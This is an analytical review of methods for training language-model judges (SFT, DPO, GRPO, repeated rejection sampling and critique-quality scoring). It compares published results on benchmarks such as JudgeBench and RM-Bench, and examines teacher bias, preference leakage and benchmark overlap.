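A developer could also train the old judge further on new answers. Singh and colleagues tested this with DPO on DeepScaleR. They gave each judge trained on weak answers one further pass of training, on strong answers, and raised β to 1.0 to keep the judge closer to its starting point.

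| Starting model | Tested on | Weak answers only | Weak, then strong | Strong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| | Strong | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| | Strong | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| | Strong | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

In the table, judges trained only on strong answers led the continued judges by 3.7, 4.3 and 3.7 points. This contradicts Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit of retraining from scratch over continued training largely disappears. The values near zero in their figure are the continued judges' gains over the old judges on strong answers, which were 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points.

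As the paper says, continued training made accuracy more even across the two kinds of answers. For the two Mistral models, this was partly because accuracy on weak answers fell. With β at its usual 0.1, the same two models lost 1.7 and 3.0 points on strong answers, the kind they had just trained on. The continued judges had only one pass over the strong answers, compared with three for the judges trained from scratch, so a longer run might have helped.

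### Reinforcement learning with checkable verdicts

In reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher, the judge writes several judgements of each training input. Each one earns a reward, such as 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the others for the same input:

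$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here R_i is the reward for judgement i, and R̄ and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 12 of 16 judgements are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +0.58 and each incorrect one has −1.73. Training raises the probability of judgements with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, but limits how far each update can go. Like DPO, GRPO learns from incorrect judgements, but it uses the judge's current mistakes instead of a fixed set collected beforehand. If all the judgements in a group get the same reward, the judge learns nothing from that input.

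*J4R*, a Salesforce paper from May 2025, compares this approach with SFT and DPO. The team built about 10,000 answer pairs from mathematics and logical reading problems and used them to train CompassJudger-7B, which was already a judge. For SFT and DPO, Llama-3.1-70B wrote the judgements. Accuracy here means consistent accuracy. ReasoningJudgeBench is the team's own set of 1,483 difficult pairs.

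| Training | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| SFT | 42.9% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 68.3% | 38.8% | 69.7% |
| GRPO | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

DPO beat SFT on JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench, and GRPO beat DPO. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so DPO's 3.7-point lead over SFT there amounts to 13 pairs. Its 5.9-point lead on ReasoningJudgeBench is firmer evidence. SFT made an existing judge clearly worse on both benchmarks, while DPO left its scores roughly unchanged.

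J4R offers two reasons for the poor results of SFT and DPO. The teacher's judgements don't resemble what the judge would write itself, and the teacher's ability limits what the judge can learn. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects from that of the loss. Separating them would also require training with SFT and DPO on judgements sampled from CompassJudger itself.

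The team's new method, EIS-GRPO, treats the two orders of an answer pair as versions of one problem. The judge writes 16 judgements for each order. Each judgement's advantage is the sum of two comparisons, one with all 32 judgements and one with the 16 in the same order. The comparison with all 32 trains the judge to ignore the order, and the comparison within each order makes sure it improves on both. With only the comparison with all 32, accuracy on JudgeBench stayed at 49.1%.

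The team also trained a judge with ordinary GRPO on both orders of every pair. With twice the training time, it reached 51.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 56.9% for EIS-GRPO. EIS-GRPO's advantage therefore came from linking the two orders during training rather than just from including both.

The specialised training lowered the judge's accuracy on HHH Alignment from 83.3% to 77.8% but raised it by 2.7 points on a test of summaries.

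### FARE's return to SFT

Five months later, Xu and colleagues at the same laboratory trained the FARE judges with a form of SFT. The two main alternatives were training on a teacher's judgements and reinforcement learning. They objected to using a teacher because its judgements differ from the model's own and the choice of teacher strongly affects the result. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, but they argued that it takes too much computation to apply easily to millions of examples.

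Their method, repeated rejection sampling, works in rounds:

1. The judge writes four judgements of each input in a new batch.
2. The developers randomly keep one correct judgement per input, if there is one.
3. They convert a fixed share of the judgements to bare verdicts.
4. They train the judge with SFT, starting with inputs where all four judgements were correct and ending with those where only one was.
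5. The updated judge writes the judgements for the next batch.

Training a judge on its own correct judgements works differently from SFT on a teacher's outputs. If the judge trained on all of its own samples, the updates would cancel out on average, because it already writes those judgements as often as they appear in the training data. Keeping only the correct ones raises their probability and lowers that of other outputs the judge tends to write, including its mistakes, even though those mistakes never appear in the loss.

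Con-J's SFT version also learned from its own correct judgements, but improved by only 1 to 2 points. FARE's training differs in its repeated rounds, bare verdicts and much larger dataset. Its 2.5 million examples cover pairwise comparison, single ratings, finding mistakes in individual steps, and checking answers with and without a reference.

The next table compares each FARE judge with the model it started from. PPE Correctness covers reasoning, and When2Call covers the use of software tools.

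| Benchmark | 8B, before and after | 20B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 48.3% → 55.7% | 59.4% → 64.3% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 40.6% → 51.1% | 50.5% → 57.1% |
| PPE Correctness | 60.5% → 63.8% | 71.7% → 74.4% |
| RM-Bench | 78.1% → 79.2% | 89.9% → 90.5% |
| When2Call | 59.7% → 80.3% | 61.3% → 76.7% |

The largest gains by far were in tool use, and much of that improvement probably came from the training data, which Xu and colleagues had created by inserting errors into correct tool calls. The smaller judge, FARE-8B, also learned partly from a teacher model, because they first used SFT to train the base version of Qwen3-8B on outputs from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The standard chat version of Qwen3-8B did slightly better than FARE-8B on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench.

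The paper's main experiments don't compare repeated rejection sampling with DPO on the same data. Xu and colleagues cite other research in which repeated rejection sampling was competitive with reinforcement learning. J4R's published scores are roughly consistent with this, since FARE-8B was about 1 point behind J4R on JudgeBench and 6 points ahead on ReasoningJudgeBench. However, FARE-8B had a different starting model and about 250 times as many training examples.

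FARE-20B also beat the 70-billion-parameter SFR-Judge by 14 points at choosing the best of ten answers to math problems. This comparison is weak evidence about SFT and DPO, because FARE-20B started from OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-20B.

### Four objectives for code judges

In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested DPO, two related objectives and GRPO on judges that choose between computer programs. One of the related objectives, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from single judgements marked as good or bad, so it needs no pairs. The other, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), uses pairs but no reference model, and includes an SFT term.

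Qin and colleagues compare how strongly each objective responds to a training example. For DPO, KTO and ORPO, let q = σ(m), where m grows as the judge more strongly favours the correct judgement. For GRPO, let p be the probability of a correct verdict. The two λs are constants.

| Objective | Strength of the response | When it is largest |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $1-q$ | The judge strongly favours the incorrect judgement |
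| KTO | $\lambda q(1-q)$ | The judge is undecided |
| ORPO | $\lambda_0(1-q)$ | The judge strongly favours the incorrect judgement |
| GRPO | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | The judge is right half the time |

If someone supplies a correct judgement, DPO can correct a mistake that the judge always makes. GRPO can't, because the judge never produces a correct judgement to reward.

Each judge chose one of several programs for each of 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Accuracy is the share of problems for which the chosen program passed every test.

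| Starting model | Objective | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DPO | 81.7% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | KTO | 83.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | ORPO | 81.7% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 83.4% | 69.0% |

The three objectives used on the larger model are practically tied. KTO beat DPO by two problems overall and by one among the hard problems. The scale is also narrow, because choosing at random gives 76.0% and a perfect judge would reach 87.0%. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge did as well as the larger ones, but its starting model is newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GRPO.

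Qin and colleagues mainly studied the same problem as Singh and colleagues, in which a judge trained on old answers has to assess new ones. They had many older problems with programs written by weaker models and a small set of newer problems with programs written by stronger ones. They used the small set to weight the older examples rather than training on it. An example gained weight if learning from it also lowered the loss on the newer set.

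| Use of the newer set, with GRPO | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 83.4% | 69.0% |
| Added to the training data | 82.8% | 67.7% |
| Used to weight six groups of older examples | 84.7% | 71.6% |

The weighted judge beat the other two by a statistically significant margin across ten evaluation runs. Only the judge's sampling was repeated, not its training, so another training run could give a different gap. Weighting also helped or made no difference with DPO, KTO and ORPO. With DPO, the best version raised accuracy on hard problems from 65.6% to 68.9%, a gain of two problems. On this evidence, the choice of examples mattered at least as much as the choice among these three objectives.

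Reinforcement learning has not made the older methods redundant. Every GRPO run in this study began with a short stage of SFT. The DPO, KTO and ORPO judges each needed one GPU to train, while the much smaller GRPO judge needed two, one of them just to generate judgements. *J4R* is the only one of these studies to compare SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from the same starting judge and inputs, and its ranking covers reasoning problems with known answers. When the labels are human preferences, the reward is only as reliable as those labels.

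## What the judge takes over from the model that wrote its feedback

Prometheus and SFR-Judge both learned from critiques written by another model. Through this training data, a judge can pick up the other model's standards, mistakes and style. GPT-4 supplied both the critiques and the labels for Prometheus. For SFR-Judge, Llama wrote the critiques, but its verdicts were checked against labels that came mostly from people, so the judge also learned from those labels.

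### Agreement with GPT-4 and with people

The scores given by the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 have a correlation of 0.88 with GPT-4's on Feedback Bench but only 0.55 with people's on FLASK. This gap may reflect the differences between the two tests as well as those between GPT-4's standards and human ones.

FLASK has scores from both GPT-4-1106 and people for the same answers, so we can separate the effect of changing the test from the effect of comparing the judge with people instead of GPT-4. Kim and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.617 between the judge and GPT-4 on FLASK. Changing the test therefore accounts for 0.265 of the total drop of 0.337, or nearly four fifths, and switching from GPT-4 to people accounts for the other 0.072.

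Part of the test effect does not come from judge training. The untrained Mistral-7B also does 0.138 better on Feedback Bench than on FLASK, probably because GPT-4 wrote the Feedback Bench answers to fit five distinct levels of quality. The remaining 0.127 is Prometheus 2's extra advantage on data like its own.

The 0.88 may measure agreement with the scores GPT-4 was aiming for rather than with its assessments. Kim and colleagues label the reference scores "GPT-4-0613", but the first 7-billion-parameter Prometheus has a correlation of 0.847 with them, exactly the same as its earlier correlation with the *intended* scores on new rubrics. The newer GPT-4-1106 reaches only 0.753. The judge seems to be better than the newer GPT-4 at recovering the score the older one was aiming for, which is a much narrower skill than judging answers well.

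The drop of 0.072 isn't clearly the teacher's doing either. SFR-Judge learned from Llama's critiques, and its scores are also closer to GPT-4's than to people's. Wang and colleagues measured these correlations with their own set-up, so the figures for Prometheus 2 differ from those above:

| Judge | FLASK, people | FLASK, GPT-4 | BiGGen-Bench, people | BiGGen-Bench, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
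| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The gap is about the same size for all three judges on FLASK. Human scores may be noisier, or language models may share some preferences regardless of which model wrote their training feedback. SFR-Judge isn't a perfect control, though, because its training data included the Prometheus sets.

Comparing GPT-4 with a model that had no part in the training gives a better sign of GPT-4's influence. Kim and colleagues also collected scores from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The table shows the correlations for Mistral-7B before judge training and for the Prometheus 2 judge made from it.

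| Test | With GPT-4-1106 | With Claude 3 Opus | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Bench | 0.486 → 0.666 | 0.561 → 0.654 | – |
| MT-Bench | 0.284 → 0.548 | 0.396 → 0.517 | – |
| FLASK | 0.448 → 0.617 | 0.437 → 0.561 | 0.377 → 0.545 |

Before training, the model agreed more with Claude than with GPT-4 on two of the three tests, but afterwards it agreed more with GPT-4 on all three. Its agreement rose by an average of 0.20 with GPT-4 and 0.11 with Claude. The larger Prometheus 2 has the same pattern, with gains of 0.14 and 0.09. Some of this difference could come from the choice of merging method, since the developers compared methods partly by their correlation with GPT-4-1106. Still, the judge seems to have learned something specific to its teacher.

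On FLASK, training raised the judge's correlation with human scores by 0.168, almost as much as its correlation with GPT-4's scores, which rose by 0.169. Imitating GPT-4 was therefore a good way to get closer to human opinion in 2024, at least for a model starting at Mistral-7B's level.

### Is the teacher a ceiling?

A student that only copied its teacher could at best match it. The 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge comes close to matching its teacher on pairwise comparisons. Its average accuracy is 80.9%, while the 70-billion-parameter teacher, which was not trained as a judge, scores 80.8% to 82.1% with comparable prompts. The 12-billion-parameter judge scores in the same range, at 81.5% to 81.7%.

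But the small judges may have stopped there because of their size, and the limit doesn't hold on the other tasks. On yes/no classification, the 8-billion-parameter judge scores 85.4% and the teacher 83.6%. On single ratings, the correlations are 0.68 for the judge and 0.67 for the teacher.

The 70-billion-parameter judge is more informative because it was trained from the same model that wrote its feedback. It still gained 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points on pairwise comparisons, depending on the prompt, and reached 84.3% with the best prompt. The gain most likely came from the labels, though practice on in-domain material may also have helped. For example, a 10-point rise on Preference Bench alone would add 1.4 points to the average over seven benchmarks.

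Labels can help because a teacher often produces some correct judgements even when its usual verdict is wrong. Suppose the correct verdict is A, but the teacher chooses A in only three of 20 samples. A judge trained to copy the teacher's usual verdict would learn to choose B. With the label, the developer can train the judge to prefer A instead, using the three judgements for A as correct examples and the other 17 as incorrect ones.

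This works only if at least one of the 20 samples is correct. Drawing more samples makes that more likely, but the extra correct judgements may be lucky guesses.

A developer could measure what the labels add by training the same judge twice, once on the real labels and once on the teacher's majority verdicts. Any advantage for the first judge would come from the labels. Comparing SFR-Judge with its teacher doesn't isolate that advantage, because the comparison also includes the effects of response deduction and practice with the output format.

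Self-taught Evaluator is a rougher comparison. It has no stronger teacher and improves a Llama-3.1-70B model through repeated SFT and DPO on data the model helps to produce, with at least five rounds of data generation and training by Wang and colleagues' count. On their benchmarks, the judge averages 82.3% on pairwise comparisons, about 2 points below the largest SFR-Judge and almost the same as the Llama model without this training, using its best prompt.

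The average combines uneven results. Self-taught Evaluator scores 90.0% on EvalBiasBench, against 85.0% for the largest SFR-Judge, but it is less consistent, at 84.4% against 91.4%. Wang and colleagues point out that Self-taught Evaluator's training data closely resembles the way EvalBiasBench's misleading answers were made. Training without a stronger teacher removes one source of inherited errors, but the judge can still pick up patterns from the procedure that made its data.

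### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Rejection sampling keeps judgements whose verdicts match the label, even if the critique argues badly for the verdict. Suppose a teacher model's reasoning is sound in 60% of its pairwise judgements, and those verdicts are always right. In the other 40%, it picks A or B at random and writes a critique to match. Out of 100 judgements, 60 are sound, 20 are correct guesses, and 20 are wrong guesses. Rejection sampling keeps the 80 with correct verdicts, so a quarter of the critiques in the training set are unsound.

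If s is the share of sound judgements and the teacher guesses evenly among k verdicts, the unsound share of the critiques that pass the filter is

$$\frac{(1-s)/k}{s+(1-s)/k}$$

| Sound judgements | Unsound share kept, two verdicts | Unsound share kept, five scores |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2% |
| 60% | 25% | 12% |
| 30% | 54% | 32% |

A correct score from 1 to 5 is better evidence of sound reasoning than a correct choice between A and B, because it is harder to reach by guessing. The problem of correct guesses is worst on hard inputs, where the teacher guesses most, and DPO relies heavily on those inputs.

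But DPO has some protection that SFT lacks. SFT raises the probability of all 80 judgements, including the 20 lucky guesses. With DPO, lucky guesses make up a quarter of the preferred judgements, but every rejected judgement is an unlucky guess. If both kinds of guess share bad reasoning, such as praising an answer for its length, training will push that reasoning down more often than up, though not every mistake will be shared in this way.

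#### What the MetaCritique test found

Wang and colleagues tested SFR-Judge's critiques with MetaCritique, a framework that breaks critiques into simple statements. The judge receives a question and an answer, labels the answer correct or incorrect, and generates an explanation. Precision measures how factual the statements in the judge's critique are. Recall measures how many of the points in a reference critique also appear in the judge's critique. The F1 score combines the two.

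| Source of critiques | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 70B | 93.1 | 70.5 | 77.6 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 89.2 | 68.9 | 74.0 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 83.0 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| Auto-J 13B | 76.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Self-taught Evaluator 70B | 77.6 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| People | 83.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |

The precision scores are high, and the two larger judges beat the human critiques on every measure. But GPT-4 extracts the statements, checks them, and writes the reference critique. A critique gets no recall credit for a good point that GPT-4 left out. Auto-J, which learned from GPT-4's judgements, has the highest recall in the table despite its low precision. Wang and colleagues think its critiques naturally fit the GPT-4 reference better. The human critiques have no such advantage, so their low recall doesn't mean they are worse.

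High precision also doesn't rule out lucky guesses. "Answer B mentions a famous opera house" is a true statement but a poor reason to choose B when the question asks for Australia's capital. The test also uses yes/no classification, so it shows little about how the judges justify a choice between two answers. Without scores for the Llama models before judge training, it can't show whether that training made the critiques better or worse.

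#### Training on the quality of the critique

One solution is to score the critiques before training on them. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, treat a critique as an argument that should support its verdict. Their method, DeCert, uses language models to score each critique on three qualities:

- Soundness: are the claims true, and do the conclusions follow from them?
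- Coverage: does the critique deal with the differences that matter most?
- Decision support: do the verified claims justify the verdict?

The earlier train example shows why all three are useful. The user has a 25-minute walk and wants to arrive ten minutes before a 14:10 train. Answer A recommends leaving at 13:35, and answer B recommends 13:45. These invented critiques all reach the correct verdict, A:

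| Critique | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| "B would arrive at 14:20, after the train has left. A." | Soundness: B would arrive at 14:10. |
| "A is shorter and easier to read. A." | Coverage: it ignores the arrival times. |
| "Both arrive before the departure time, and B explains more. A." | Decision support: the reasons favour B. |

The third critique also contains a false claim about B, so its soundness would be low as well. A filter that checks only the verdict would keep all three critiques.

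Sun and colleagues combine the scores for soundness, S, coverage, C, and decision support, D, with a geometric mean, which stops a high score on one from making up for a very low score on another. They then add the correctness of the verdict, O, which is 1 or 0:

$$Q = (S\,C\,D)^{1/3}, \qquad Q_{\text{total}} = \frac{O+\lambda Q}{1+\lambda}, \qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

Because λ is below 1, a correct verdict with the worst critique still ranks above an incorrect verdict with the best one.

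For each input, the researchers collected three judgements from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If only some verdicts were correct, they paired the highest-scoring judgement with the lowest-scoring one. If all eight were correct, they could still pair the best critique with the worst if the gap was large enough. SFR-Judge's method would produce no pair from such an input. About 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs came from this step. They first trained each judge with SFT on about 10,000 of the best judgements, then with DPO on the pairs.

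DeCert raised accuracy on RM-Bench over judges trained on verdict correctness alone, from 63.3% to 67.0% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 73.5% to 76.2% with Qwen3-8B. On JudgeBench, consistent accuracy rose from 39.1% to 42.6% with Llama and from 48.3% to 52.0% with Qwen. The JudgeBench gains are only 12 or 13 pairs per model, but both models improved on both benchmarks. Adding training pairs in which both verdicts are correct also made the training set larger, which may explain some of the gain.

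The critiques improved too. Sun and colleagues report that non sequiturs fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, while generic claims without concrete evidence fell less, from 35.0% to 25.1%. They also made small edits to 1,000 answer pairs to change an important fact, then checked whether the critique changed with it. With DeCert, the share of critiques that changed rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. This is stronger evidence than a factuality score, because a judge can't pass by repeating a stock explanation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it still doesn't prove the judge reached its verdict for the reasons it gave.

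They also report results for each training stage. On HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, SFT on the best judgements raised Llama's consistent accuracy from 45.2% to 54.1%, and DPO raised it to 60.0%. SFT barely changed Qwen's accuracy, from 53.6% to 53.8%, while DPO raised it to 62.9%. Choosing good critiques for SFT was therefore not always enough to improve the judge substantially. As with RISE-Judge, though, the DPO stage added new training material as well as a new loss.

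DeCert mostly adds another model that can miss things, rather than removing the teacher's influence. If the model that lists the important differences consistently misses something, the judge gets no credit for identifying it.

### Favouring answers that resemble the teacher's

Developers often use the same model, or a closely related one, to write a chatbot's training data and then to assess the trained chatbot. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this inflates the scores of the trained chatbot, which it calls a student.

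GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers used SFT to train separate student models on each set of answers, starting from the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The original three models then acted as prompted judges and compared the students' answers on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

Let W_ij be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The leakage score compares the win rate from the student's own teacher with the average from both judges:

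$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right], \qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

For example, suppose each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%. The average for each student is 50%, so the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. A score of 0 means that, on average, being the student's teacher makes no difference. These are the results averaged over the two benchmarks:

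| Pair of teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The large effects all involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, so each could favour the other's students without affecting the score. The measure also can't distinguish favouritism from a legitimate difference in standards for a good answer, because it includes no human verdicts.

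Li and colleagues therefore ran another test on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a GPT-4 student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose the student's answer when the other was better, and how often it rejected the student's answer when that one was better. The first error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but telling the judge to avoid bias didn't help.

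Style seems to cause part of the favouritism. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic cues, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were bad at recognising their students' answers when asked, so the favouritism doesn't depend on recognising them.

#### From prompted judges to trained ones

The closest case to Prometheus in this study is what Li and colleagues call inheritance, where one model learns from another's outputs. They trained a new Mistral student on answers written by an earlier Mistral student, which had itself been trained on GPT-4o or Gemini data. The original judges still favoured the new student by 19.3% with the same prompts and 22.3% with different ones, so a teacher's traits can survive two rounds of training.

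In that test, though, the inheriting model wrote the answers, whereas Prometheus inherits as a judge. Li and colleagues include this case in their definition, but their experiment doesn't measure whether a GPT-4-trained judge favours GPT-4's students. The shift from Claude's scores towards GPT-4's makes such a bias plausible, as does the effect of style, since Prometheus learned to give its highest scores to answers written by GPT-4. A developer could test for the bias by giving Prometheus human-labelled pairs of answers written by students of different teachers and comparing its errors.

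A judge's relationship to the teacher also matters. When GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score fell to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 2.8%. Judging with a different version of the teacher reduces the problem, but an unrelated model would be safer.

#### Does DPO pass on less than SFT?

Li and colleagues found a leakage score of 23.6% for students trained with SFT and 5.2% for those trained with DPO. The comparison can't show how much of this difference comes from the loss, because the students also learned from different data. The SFT students learned to imitate the teacher's answers. The DPO students trained first on human-written answers and then on the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers, so they never had to imitate the teacher's writing. The students were also models that answer questions, not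 judges.

When the training data are more closely matched, DPO can bring a model closer to its teacher than SFT does. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains models to reconstruct a teacher's reasoning from its final answers. The SFT and DPO versions used the same number of examples, but DPO also learned from rejected reasoning. DPO scored 2.7 to 6.9 percentage points higher on how well its reconstructions matched the source teacher. This study isn't about judges either, but it shows that DPO doesn't automatically weaken a teacher's influence.

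The two results are compatible if DPO passes on whatever distinguishes the preferred outputs from the rejected ones. When the preferred outputs are closer to the teacher's, DPO makes the student more like the teacher. When both outputs in a pair come from the teacher, as in SFR-Judge's critique pairs, DPO should pass on much less of the teacher's style because both outputs share it, though the SFT term can still teach it.

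Two later papers suggest that a judge's preferences don't simply follow from its training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tests models at different stages of general chat training and finds that SFT and DPO added no preference for predictable writing when the models acted as judges. But training made the models fail a more basic test, which asked whether an intact story or a shuffled copy was more creative. Before chat training, the models chose the intact story 88% and 95% of the time. None of the trained versions passed, and most of them tended to answer "A" regardless of the order of the stories.

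*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) trains models to rank texts, using one judge to produce the training scores and a different judge to assess the results. Under the second judge, a small student ranked texts much better than the larger model that had taught it. According to the paper, the larger model had fitted the first judge's quirks, which the smaller one couldn't represent as well. The first judge could have rewarded those quirks if it had assessed the results, which is a good reason not to test a judge mainly against its own teacher.

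### Where the rejected judgements come from

The same reasoning applies to the rejected judgement in a pair. In an early SFR-Judge experiment, taking the incorrect judgements from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of the 70-billion-parameter teacher made the judge worse.

The judge being trained also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the worse version learned from its own initial mistakes. Those should have been the most relevant ones, but having both judgements come from the same model seems to have mattered more. The 1.3-point drop in accuracy is small enough to be chance in a single training run, but the 5.2-point drop in consistency is harder to dismiss.

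Con-J and RISE-Judge avoid this trade-off because the judge writes both judgements itself, but this works only if the judge can already produce some correct ones.

*FairJudge* takes nearly the opposite approach, using a stronger teacher's judgements as the preferred examples and those of the current judge or a weaker one as the rejected examples. The pairs are meant to teach the judge to ignore answer order, length and formatting. But DPO also rewards agreement with the teacher where the teacher is biased, so the judge can learn the teacher's biases.

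DPO still helped FairJudge, whose full version trains with SFT, DPO and then GRPO. Leaving out DPO lowered its agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test set from 76.8% to 75.7%. Agreement fell from 78.8% to 77.6% on the JudgeLM test set, and from 71.5% to 68.2% on FairJudge's own benchmark, which was made with the same pipeline as the training data. The drop was largest on FairJudge's benchmark and smallest on the human labels. This would be expected if part of the gain came from learning the conventions of the training data, but the differences between the tests are too small to settle it. Training a version on pairs written entirely by one model would show whether the stronger teacher helped through its better judgement or only through a style that DPO could recognise.

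## How the judges do on tests they were not built for

Developers usually choose the benchmarks for their own judges, and some of those benchmarks resemble the training data. Comparisons between judge families have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues compared Prometheus 2, Skywork-Critic and their own SFR-Judge on seven pairwise benchmarks. SFR-Judge came first, though a closer look reduces its lead.

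### The seven-benchmark comparison

The table shows accuracy on the benchmarks in per cent. InstruSum compares summaries written to detailed instructions. Auto-J Eval covers everyday requests and, in this comparison, lets the judge declare a tie. LFQA compares long answers by GPT-3.5 with answers by human experts.

| Judge | RewardBench | InstruSum | Auto-J Eval | HHH Alignment | LFQA | EvalBiasBench | Preference Bench |
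|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 72.0 | 67.6 | 56.0 | 79.6 | 72.3 | 40.0 | 95.2 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 74.5 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 84.2 | 74.2 | 46.3 | 87.7 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 89.0 | 77.9 | 56.4 | 89.1 | 64.2 | 85.0 | 80.8 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 93.3 | 83.7 | 57.3 | 90.3 | 69.6 | 92.5 | 86.6 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 88.7 | 74.9 | 60.3 | 94.1 | 68.9 | 85.0 | 94.4 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 90.3 | 75.2 | 62.5 | 92.3 | 71.2 | 82.5 | 96.9 |
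| SFR-Judge 70B | 92.7 | 82.7 | 63.5 | 94.6 | 75.0 | 85.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 76.9 | 51.3 | 93.2 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 78.6 |

Wang and colleagues argue that judges trained on small pairwise datasets generalize poorly to other material. The results support this on long answers, where Skywork-Critic is weak, but not on summaries, where it beats SFR-Judge at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both versions of Prometheus 2 beat the two smaller SFR-Judge models on LFQA, the test of long answers, although they trail them badly on most other tests.

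The paper also contains an arithmetic error that affects one of its claims. It gives the larger Skywork-Critic an average of 80.03%, but the seven scores in its row average 81.90%. Wang and colleagues say that even their smallest judge beats this model on average, but with the corrected figure, only the 70-billion-parameter SFR-Judge does.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the averages. Preference Bench is in-domain for both Prometheus 2 and SFR-Judge, and Auto-J Eval puts Skywork-Critic, which can't declare a tie, at a disadvantage. The next table gives the averages without these two tests.

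| Judge | All seven | Without Preference Bench | Without Preference Bench and Auto-J Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 69.0 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 69.9 | 66.9 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 77.5 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 81.9 | 81.1 | 85.9 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 80.9 | 78.7 | 82.3 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 81.5 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 84.3 | 82.3 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.8 | 76.5 | 81.5 |

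The two 70-billion-parameter judges perform about equally well on the five remaining benchmarks. Auto-J Eval is still relevant for users who need a judge that can declare ties, and SFR-Judge has a real advantage there.

RewardBench isn't neutral either. *JudgeBench* points out that RewardBench's maths pairs come from the research behind PRM800K, a dataset that developers often train on. SFR-Judge's training data includes PRM800K, which may explain part of its lead over Skywork-Critic on RewardBench's reasoning section. Skywork-Critic's training data probably overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

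The small SFR-Judge's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 4.1 points to 0.8 in the last column. GPT-4o's score on Auto-J Eval is suspiciously low, 10 points below the cheaper GPT-4o-mini's. *Think-J* reports 69.8% for GPT-4o on the Auto-J test set, though it may handle ties differently. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so beating it is weak evidence of how a judge compares with prompted models today.

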